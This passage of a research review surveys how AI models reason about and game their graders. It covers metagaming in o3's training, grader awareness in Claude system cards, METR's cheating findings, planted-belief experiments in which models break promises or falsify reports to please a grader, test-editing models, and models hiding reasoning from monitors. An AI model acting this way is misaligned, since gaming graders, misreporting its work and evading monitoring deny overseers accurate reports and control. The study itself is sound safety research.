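The trained model didn't apply the rule sensibly to new thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5, a threshold it had been trained on, but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. One reason may be that hardly any of the training examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so the model had in effect learned to answer cautiously at 0.5 and almost never at 0.9.

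Adding training examples at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 helped. The new version answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never answered a question at one threshold after declining it at a looser one. At 0.4 and 0.6, which weren't in its training, it scored better than it would have by never answering, but at 0.75 it did not. Moon trained this version only once and on 50% more examples, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement. The original recipe worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at 0.75, a threshold that wasn't in its training.

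A small change in wording undid most of this. Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before each question and left the threshold at 0.75. The first OLMo 3 version went from answering 1% of questions to more than 90%, and the version with extra examples also answered 93%. When Moon described the same kind of rule as a penalty for errors, the first version answered between 32% and 42% of questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty grew. A length limit doesn't affect whether a guess is worth the risk, so these models had learned to abstain in response to particular wording.

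## What models write about graders that nobody described

The small model that gave up on logic puzzles never cited points as a reason, but frontier models sometimes write about scoring even when the prompt doesn't mention a grader. Developers and outside testers have found these remarks in training, in tests and occasionally in everyday use.

### Metagaming in a training run

Schoen and Nitishinskaya took the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. In their usage, metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness because the model doesn't have to decide whether it is in a test. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might notice a violation is metagaming, whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use.

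Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't consider this reasoning harmful in itself. They worry that a model would need it to get around monitoring, and that a model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked may behave differently when it doesn't.

They studied the part of OpenAI o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. They ran two kinds of test on versions of the model saved at different points in this training. Alignment tests put the model in situations where it could lie, cheat or deliberately underperform, while capability tests gave it hard engineering tasks. They then used an automated monitor to check each reasoning trace for metagaming.

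The researchers also counted a narrower set of statements, such as "This looks like a test of alignment". On alignment tests, these rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, even though the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests they stayed at zero, so the model hadn't started calling every test an alignment test. Broader metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

Some of the speculation was specific. Given an impossible coding task, the model wrote about whether "hidden tests" would detect its workaround for the requirements. In another scenario, it wrote about whether a language model would do the scoring or the grader would look for certain keywords. It also searched its working environment more and more often for a grader that it assumed was there.

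Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", rare early on, also became more common and more often referred to something outside the scenario. The researchers had to read many traces by hand to notice this, because a simple search for "grader" or "test" would have missed it.

When researchers directly asked the model to tell test transcripts from real ones, it didn't get significantly better over the same period. The training seems to have made it more likely to mention testing, but not better at recognising a test.

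### Longer reasoning and reversed incentives

A model might mention graders more often because it writes more. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this on a test in which the model records measurements that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify them. The share of traces with metagaming rose steadily during training while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length, so length can't explain the rise on this test, though it may still matter on others.

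In another comparison, the model answered questions after learning that it was being evaluated and that its score would affect whether developers deployed it. Scoring above a certain threshold would block deployment in the original version, while scoring below that threshold would block it in the reversed version. Reasoning about the evaluation, under a wide range of definitions, increased over training only in the original version.

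Both prompts mentioned an evaluation, so the mention alone can't account for the increase. The most likely explanation is that answering well has an unwelcome consequence in the original version, so the model may wonder whether the test is really of its knowledge or its honesty. In the reversed version, answering well is the obvious choice whichever is being tested. The comparison shows that the amount of metagaming depends on the incentives in the scenario, but it doesn't show that metagaming determined the answers.

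Schoen later described a similar pattern across other tasks. Requests to fix bugs often led to speculation about hidden tests, while very simple coding problems and single questions in a chat produced almost none.

### After safety training and in everyday use

The next table compares a version of o3 from late in this training with the released model, which had also been through safety training. A misaligned action is the behaviour the test is designed to detect, such as falsifying the measurements.

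| Test | Metagaming, before safety training | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying measurements | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Safety training hardly affected metagaming on the coding task but more than doubled it on the questions. On the falsification test, metagaming and misbehaviour both almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to stop writing about the grader.

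Metagaming is much rarer in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a conversation can contain many turns and the samples came from different models.

The reviewers read only what an automated filter had flagged, so both figures leave out anything the filter missed. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model recognized it was in real use. The gap between these rates and those in the table is still very large, which is unsurprising because the tests set up conflicts between instructions, honesty and consequences, while most people's requests give a model little reason to write about a hidden grader.

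### Claude models in training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on testing before the model's release, calls speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the model's training. The most interesting examples come from tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Nothing in these tasks explicitly mentioned training or grading, though some details hinted that the sessions were artificial, such as a bare machine with only one usable application or unusually detailed instructions.

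In one example, an early version of the model was adding a promotional post to a business's scheduling tool. The user wanted a hashtag to appear in the signature, not in the post. While deciding whether to add the signature by hand, the model listed what "the grader probably checks". The list seems mostly to restate the user's instructions, so "the grader" may have been little more than another name for the user.

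In a less excusable example, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model could have pointed this out, but it guessed that the grader's clock might be running behind and considered how to satisfy the grader. Anthropic worries that such a model cares more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding.

Anthropic saw no clear examples of this in the final model, which also misbehaved less overall than earlier ones. But the evidence that the habit did no harm is incomplete. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reviewed a draft of the assessment and noted that no test checked specifically whether the model gamed the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

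Anthropic also looked for awareness of graders that the model didn't write down. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning and decoded its activity at 50 random points in each. A Claude model then judged whether any description was about a grader or marking scheme.

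In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions mentioned a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's own writing did. In 0.5% of all episodes, the awareness appeared "exploitative", meaning the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

Anthropic doesn't trust these figures as precise estimates. Fifty points cover only a small part of a long episode, so the true rate could be higher, but the tool can also produce false descriptions and the Claude model can misjudge them. The 5% is an average over training, so it may not apply to the released model.

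Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives more detail on grader awareness in coding tasks. The measurements come from another version of the model, which Anthropic says differs in important ways from the released one. The researchers grouped the training tasks by the risk that a model could exploit a grader that was itself a model. Grader awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Most of the awareness was "nominal", meaning the descriptions mentioned only that a grader existed.

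The researchers checked this with a second method. They recorded the model's activity after the words "The Assistant is writing code" and after versions with an added statement that the code would be graded. They used the difference as a signature of grader awareness. Within the high-risk group, the signature was stronger in episodes that the first method had flagged, which makes it less likely that the autoencoder's output was entirely spurious.

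Nominal and exploitative awareness both increased during training on the high-risk tasks. The number of reasoning traces that mentioned nonexistent guidelines or instructions also increased, though it was far smaller than the number of episodes the autoencoder flagged. A developer who read only the traces would have seen the increase but badly underestimated how common grader awareness was.

Anthropic found little grader awareness when its own staff used the model, which resembles the low rates in OpenAI's traffic. But awareness fell only modestly when researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests, so unrealistic prompts explain only part of the difference between training and use. Suppressing the signature mainly changed how the model presented its work; for example, it became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls.

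### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an outside evaluation group, saw similar reasoning when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR could read the model's unedited reasoning and reports "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", but doesn't say how often this occurred.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

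A high rate of cheating doesn't show how often a model wrote about a grader. The model could exploit a bug without mentioning scoring, or speculate at length about hidden tests and then do the task properly. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

### Why a trace can mislead

A model can be wrong about its grader. On the five alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, o3 mentioned "Redwood" (Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation) more often than "OpenAI". METR had earlier found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but wrongly attributed it to Redwood. The models may use the name for anything related to safety testing. o3 also sometimes drew conclusions from "similar tasks" that it may have made up.

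Reasoning about a grader may also have no effect on what the model does. In one test, o3 privately answered a survey about possible upgrades and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse the upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. As training went on, the model wrote more about oversight and what might earn a reward, but its rate of misbehavior fluctuated and ended close to where it had started. Speculation about the grader could have encouraged honesty in some reasoning traces and dishonesty in others, but the traces don't show this clearly.

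The traces are hard to interpret partly because the model seldom settled on one theory. It used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably and considered many possible rewards in the same trace, so a reader can easily pick out the sentence that fits the final action and treat it as the reason. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model's reasons for misbehaving can't be read directly from its traces. They also found no sign that it had adopted a malicious character.

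The written reasons can be incomplete too. In one coding episode, Mythos 5 recognised that its task was graded and used a completed reference solution it had come across, which the task did not prohibit. It justified this in writing as ordinary engineering. According to Anthropic, the autoencoder's description of that moment was that the reasoning had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. The model's final report to the user did not mention the reference solution.

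Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

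凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Comparing a confidence estimate with a threshold is far easier than solving such problems, so a model with this ability could probably work out whether a guess was worthwhile without leaving any trace of the calculation.

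Recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use, so the result doesn't show that models conceal thoughts about graders without being told to.

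A reasoning trace that shows no misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

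### Graded episodes and ordinary use

In an online debate about this research, one critic objected to the definition of metagaming. The critic argued that a model receives only text, and that working out where the text came from and what its author wants is part of understanding it. On this view, the "scenario" has no clear boundary a model could be expected to respect. Schoen agreed that the concept is loose and could be improved, but argued that some cases are clear, such as a model that decides not to cheat because of a monitor the task never mentioned.

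The critic has a point about borderline cases, such as the test with reversed incentives, where the model was told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. A loose definition makes a single figure such as 54.5% hard to interpret, but it matters less for measuring changes during training, as long as the researchers apply the same definition to every version of the model.

The critic also argued that models adapt flexibly to a grader mainly in "graded episodes", tasks that resemble the scored ones from their training. In ordinary use, the critic argued, training leaves only fixed habits, such as stock phrases that a grader once favoured. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's tests, but the critic had never noticed it cheating in everyday programming. Much of that work was discussion of software design, which has no answer key to find.

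Schoen replied that the critic was relying too heavily on personal experience, and that models fairly regularly exploit tests in other people's everyday coding. The critic found this plausible but said it depends on the context. Schoen thought that claim was more reasonable than the one the critic's essay had seemed to make. By the end, they disagreed mostly about how often ordinary work resembles a graded episode.

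Another participant suggested that supervision might matter more than grading. Graded tasks tend to be long and done without human help, while people usually guide a model through everyday work in short steps. Either explanation could account for the low rates in OpenAI's traffic. Researchers could tell them apart by counting metagaming in long, unsupervised jobs for real users and in short graded tasks where a person checks each step.

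## Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader

Reasoning traces don't reliably show whether a model's thoughts about its grader affect what it does. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because when a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer's wishes behaves identically to one that follows the grader.

In an older experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right, which looked like seeking the coin until researchers put the coin somewhere else. Similarly, to find out whether a language model is following its grader, researchers have to make what the model believes the grader rewards differ from what it believes everyone else wants.

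### Hints in the prompt

The easiest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to put the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a short research write-up, gives an example from late in o3's capability training. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and replied "4".

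In another case, a model found a hidden file called grader.py that checked for a particular way of processing text, and then added code for it to a program that didn't need it. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity, but in tests designed to provoke the behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of attempts.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a more systematic experiment with a similar conflict. Odd and even are swapped, so a model that follows the hint gives an odd number, against its instructions. The experiment varied one detail of the prompt at a time and compared versions of o3 from early in capability training, late in capability training, and the final release.

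Over the course of training, the model followed the hint more often when the field containing it had a name such as "score" or "grade". The late version ignored the hint when the name was one such as "cost" or "loss", where lower is better, so it wasn't simply following any conspicuous hint. Rewording the instructions had a large effect, but the late version consistently followed the hint more often than the early version and the released model.

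When the researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late version still decoded it step by step in its reasoning and then followed it. It sometimes did so even when told in the prompt that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted. It also sometimes followed the hint after being warned that a person would review the reasoning behind any violation. In some traces, it decided that the warning was a bluff.

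Readers of the post disagreed about what such a model is seeking. One argued that only a model seeking immediate reward would take such obvious bait, because a model with hidden long-term goals would avoid exposing itself. The post's author replied that this version of o3 had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it had little reason to think exposure would have bad consequences. Højmark and colleagues leave this question open. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that seeks a grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else.

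### Why a model may distrust a hint

A model may not believe what a prompt tells it about its grader, because the claims these experiments require are false and often odd. It may also suspect a trap.

Højmark and colleagues found that one model chose the user's preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice. Another called the stated grader preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 treated a similar prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. A researcher who counted only the final answers would conclude that all three models put people before graders, although the first was trying to please a grader.

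### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To avoid these problems, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's belief before the test began. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that treat a false claim as true. The test prompt then doesn't have to mention a grader's preference.

The researchers started by describing a fictional world, for example one in which OpenAI's automated code grader gives higher scores to programs that use single quotation marks. A language model extracted facts from the description and turned them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, academic papers, company memos and a transcript of a staff meeting. The researchers then trained the model being tested to predict the next word in these documents, much as it had been trained on ordinary text originally.

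The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it, since the tested model might then copy the behaviour. There was good reason for this precaution, as Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to exploit its rewards could make the model do so either more or less often, even though they contained no demonstrations.

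Most of the experiments used three choices of coding style that don't affect whether a program is correct. The first was whether to build a list in Python with a list comprehension, which takes a single line, or a for-loop, which usually takes several. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks and which of two ways to handle errors.

Each experiment needed two copies of the model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers comprehensions and users who prefer loops. For the other, they described the reverse. Both copies then wrote programs for the same tasks, and the researchers calculated

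grader gap = (share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (share with comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader doesn't).

The table works through some invented rates.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Users prefer comprehensions, grader prefers loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 70% | 20% | +50 points |
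| Follows users | 20% | 70% | −50 points |
| Ignores both | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Uses more comprehensions after reading about them | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The last row shows one advantage of having two copies. Reading thousands of documents about list comprehensions might make any model use them more, but this would affect both copies and so cancel out in the comparison between them.

Percentage points can be misleading when a style is already very common, because its rate has little room to rise. Højmark and colleagues therefore often report the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between how often a style appears and how often it doesn't. A rise from 20% to 70% is 2.2 on this scale, and a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4, despite being only nine percentage points. They add one imaginary program with the style and one without it to each count to avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%.

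### Separating the grader's taste from the user's

If the documents had described only the grader's preference for comprehensions, a helpful model might reasonably have inferred that users like them too, since developers presumably design graders to reward what users want. It would then have written comprehensions to help users, but would have looked like a reward-seeker.

Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their first attempts. They had trained several models to favour a known authority, so they knew the correct result. But the models' code changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used them.

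Giving users or developers the opposite preference removes this excuse if the model remembers both preferences. In one published trace, a late version of o3 recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The model may not have noticed any conflict, so its choice is weaker evidence that it would knowingly put the grader first.

The researchers tested the improved method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For the copy trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points.

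On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy's training rather than the measurement, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new training had moved it towards users. This is plausible, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in a model's leanings than at identifying its strongest leaning.

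### The gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved at different points in its capability training, before any safety training. The researchers compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in all six possible pairs. They used three coding styles and two opposite sets of documents for each pair, so they trained 36 separate copies of each version.

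Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training relative to each of the other three authorities: users, the leadership and the law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a test in which the model makes a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller and less consistent on ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

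The small changes in the other pairs suggest that the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to any authority it read about, but they leave other explanations open. If later versions absorbed the documents better, a slight existing preference for the grader could have become more visible, while evenly matched pairs stayed near zero. Longer reasoning might also have given later versions more chances to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined both possibilities and concluded that neither adequately explained the growth.

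### When the grader rewards honesty

A model might defer to the grader on something as minor as quotation marks but still refuse to lie for it. To test this, the researchers wrote documents about cases where an obstacle prevents an agent from completing a task. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

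The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to complete a programming task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken the promise in nearly 87% of attempts before reading the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Its behavior changed greatly only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task completed. Both sets of documents reduced the early version's promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

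In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators. Again, the late version's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did.

Some of the reasoning explicitly mentioned the grader. In one trace, the late version noted that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It concluded that an honest report of failure would not pass, then made the promise and broke it. The trace shows the model considering both the leadership's preference and the grader's, and following the grader's. The researchers selected this trace, so the rates in the table are better evidence.

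Developers could easily improve a model like this by rewarding honesty, but it might stay honest only while it believed the grader was checking for honesty.

### Models trained to exploit their tests

Reward hacking is a strategy for getting a high score without doing the task properly. It doesn't require reward-seeking, since a model may have learned to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit, without any notion of who gives the score. A reward-seeker may also behave well if it believes good behaviour will score highest. Still, a model that has learned to exploit many kinds of test seems more likely than others to adapt to what a grader rewards.

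Redwood Research had trained two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Both were trained on coding tasks in which a program rewarded them when their code passed its tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training, so the models provided a fairly independent check.

During Redwood's training, the average grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5. The documents might have suited Kimi K2.5 less well, since they described an OpenAI grader and OpenAI's leadership.

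Practice at exploiting one kind of grader seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general. A narrow habit of cheating can't easily explain the increase, because the documents never mentioned editing tests, and editing tests has nothing to do with list comprehensions.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

Højmark and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking, because working out what earns a high score is useful under almost any grader. Researchers have since tried to describe such effects mathematically.

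Suppose a model speculates about its grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts score 0.7 on average and the others score 0.5, so the overall average is 0.52. If training made each kind of attempt more likely in proportion to its score, the share of attempts that include speculation would rise to 0.1 × 0.7/0.52, or about 13.5%.

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation for calculations like this. It divides the change in a trait's average level into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. For a habit that is present in a share p of attempts, the selection part is proportional to

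p(1 − p) × (average score with the habit − average score without it).

The factor p(1 − p) has the same form as the one that kept Che and colleagues' model from answering again once it had almost stopped. Because of this factor, a rare habit spreads slowly at first, and selection can't spread a habit that never appears.

The equation does not require the habit to cause the higher score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested its predictions on a model learning to solve grade-school maths problems by reinforcement learning. The researchers tracked three features, or recurring patterns, in the model's internal activity. Initially, one tended to accompany right answers, another wrong ones, and the third was neutral. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it changed, but not with the exact size or course of the change. So in principle,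 thoughts about graders could become more common because they tend to accompany careful work, even if they contribute nothing to it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four AI organisations, offers a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

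For example, if a model practises on a hundred kinds of task, a habit of writing dates in a certain format may earn points on only one of them, so training reinforces it about once in every hundred tasks. Inferring what the grader will check might help on all hundred. If the model practised only on the date task, training would reinforce the two habits equally often and might favour the simpler one.

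*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, explored this idea in a toy model. Sufficiently varied training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it was very unlikely at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it became dominant and where it didn't was roughly a straight line, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety of training has to increase by about the same factor for it to become dominant.

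However, trying to do what the user wants also works across many tasks. Variety therefore gives honest effort the same advantage over narrow habits as it gives reward-seeking, wherever graders reward honest effort. Reward-seeking gains an extra advantage only where a grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. If developers correct those mistakes so that the grader rewards exactly what they want, both strategies score equally well and training favors neither. The growth in o3's grader gap fits the prediction about variety but doesn't test it, because the researchers didn't compare runs with more and less varied tasks.

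### How far the results extend

All the evidence of growth during a real developer's training comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have encouraged reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough to affect its code. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had needed many attempts to get the method working on their own model.

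The beliefs are also artificial. Even in the original experiments, models could often repeat the invented facts when asked but failed to recall them during a task. Training on 20 million tokens of invented text may also have other effects, and the researchers didn't compare the altered models with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts. Differences in how believable the documents were could make the grader look more influential than the alternatives. Those differences are less likely to explain why the grader's influence grew over training, because every version of o3 was trained on the same documents. More capable models may eventually detect that the beliefs were planted.

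None of the tested versions of o3 had received safety training, so the 87% rate of broken promises is not an estimate for the released model. In the odd-number experiment, the released o3 followed the hint less often than the late version. But safety training doesn't necessarily remove the grader's influence. The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had prepared for public release, still had a grader gap of 33 points for list comprehensions.

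Finally, a preference for a coding style is much easier to act on than a penalty for guessing. A model that believes its grader likes single quotation marks only has to type them, but a model that believes its grader penalizes guessing has to judge how sure it is of each answer.

Researchers could adapt the method to guessing. They could train one copy of a model on documents describing a grader that deducts nine points for each error and users who always want a best guess. They could train a second copy on documents describing a grader that deducts nothing and users who prefer "I don't know" to a mistake. They would then test both copies with prompts that don't mention points. If the first copy left more questions blank, its guessing would depend on what it believed about the grader. Equal numbers of blanks would be harder to interpret, because most of the models Moon tested barely adjusted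 to a threshold even when all the numbers were in the prompt.

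## What adapting to a grader says about evaluation awareness and test scores

The experiments on o3 changed what the model believed its grader rewarded, but they did not test for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model can have this awareness without knowing how it is scored, and the reverse is also possible.

Many of the GRE candidates who left blanks in 1984 knew they were sitting an exam but seem to have been wrong about how it was scored. Conversely, suppose a librarian asks a model when a book was published and explains that a correct date will save ten minutes and a wrong one will waste thirty. A wrong answer wastes three times as much time as a correct one saves, so the error penalty is 3 and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, even though nobody is testing it.

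Most research on evaluation awareness covers only whether models recognize that they are being tested, and not whether they infer how they are graded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 questions for asking a model whether a conversation came from a test, and none of them is about how the answers were scored. The closest is whether a subtly incorrect answer would harm anyone in the real world. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, however, has separate sections on the model's awareness of evaluations and its awareness of graders, both covering awareness that the model does not express in writing.

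### What a change in answers can show

If a prompt includes a nine-point penalty for each error and the model then declines more questions, it has followed an instruction. It can do this without inferring who wrote the prompt, and it could treat the librarian's request the same way.

When the prompt doesn't mention scoring, answers that fit the grading rule are only weak evidence that the model inferred the rule, because training can produce a habit that happens to fit it. The evidence is much stronger if the answers change with the model's beliefs about its grader, as o3's did for coding style and broken promises.

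Even this wouldn't show that the model recognised a test, because it might have inferred that an automated monitor scores its work during ordinary use. A model that recognised a test but hadn't inferred how it was scored couldn't tell which way to adjust its answers. It might guess more often because exams usually reward right answers, or less often because researchers might be checking its honesty.

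### Does stating a rule announce a test?

A prompt that deducts three points for an error looks like an exam, since users rarely include scoring rules in ordinary questions. A model might therefore become more cautious because it recognizes a test rather than because of the penalty. Experiments that state scoring rules would then be unintentionally measuring evaluation awareness.

A stated grading rule reveals less about whether a model is being tested when the test was already obvious. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop writing about tests in its reasoning.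 The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the prompt identified the model as one of this family, with and without a statement that it was being evaluated.

| Prompts | Not told | Told it was being evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| IFEval (detailed writing instructions) | 2.8% | 51.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
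| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The first two resemble the questions in most abstention experiments, and stating the scoring rule for them would add little to what this model had already inferred. For requests that look like ordinary use, stating the rule would add new information. The figures probably overstate how readily other models recognise tests, because the training examples included benchmark questions marked with the symbol. Before this training, Qwen3.5-27B described MMLU questions as looking like test questions only 34.5% of the time.

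Mentioning a grader can change a model's behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real. Since these opposite claims had nearly the same effect, the models may have been responding to the seriousness of the added sentence.

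Comparing one threshold with another avoids most of this problem. A model can tell it is being tested as easily from a prompt with a 50% threshold as from one with a 90% threshold, so recognizing the test can't explain why the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more at higher thresholds. The objection is more serious for experiments that compare a single rule with no rule, such as Yang and Wang's test of a nine-point penalty. Researchers could check how much it matters by expressing the same penalty as a user's need, as in the librarian's request, and seeing whether the model abstains as often as it does when the prompt uses points.

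### How researchers measure recognition of a test

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or real use. Needham and colleagues built the first large benchmark of this kind in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best of nine frontier models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

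Li and colleagues compiled a newer set of 746 transcripts and tested 12 models on it, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model in each of the three closed-source families beat the older ones. Smaller open models do much worse. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 of them on chat transcripts, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that Needham and colleagues had reported for people.

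These scores depend heavily on the question asked and the transcripts used. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, it classified at most 5% as tests, but when they asked about the transcripts' origin, it classified more than 89% as tests. All the models in the comparison also tended to classify conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as real, so the ranking can change depending on which model generated the "real" transcripts.

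Format also matters. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. On these prompts, the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B had mostly been recognising the look of a benchmark, and its AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than chance.

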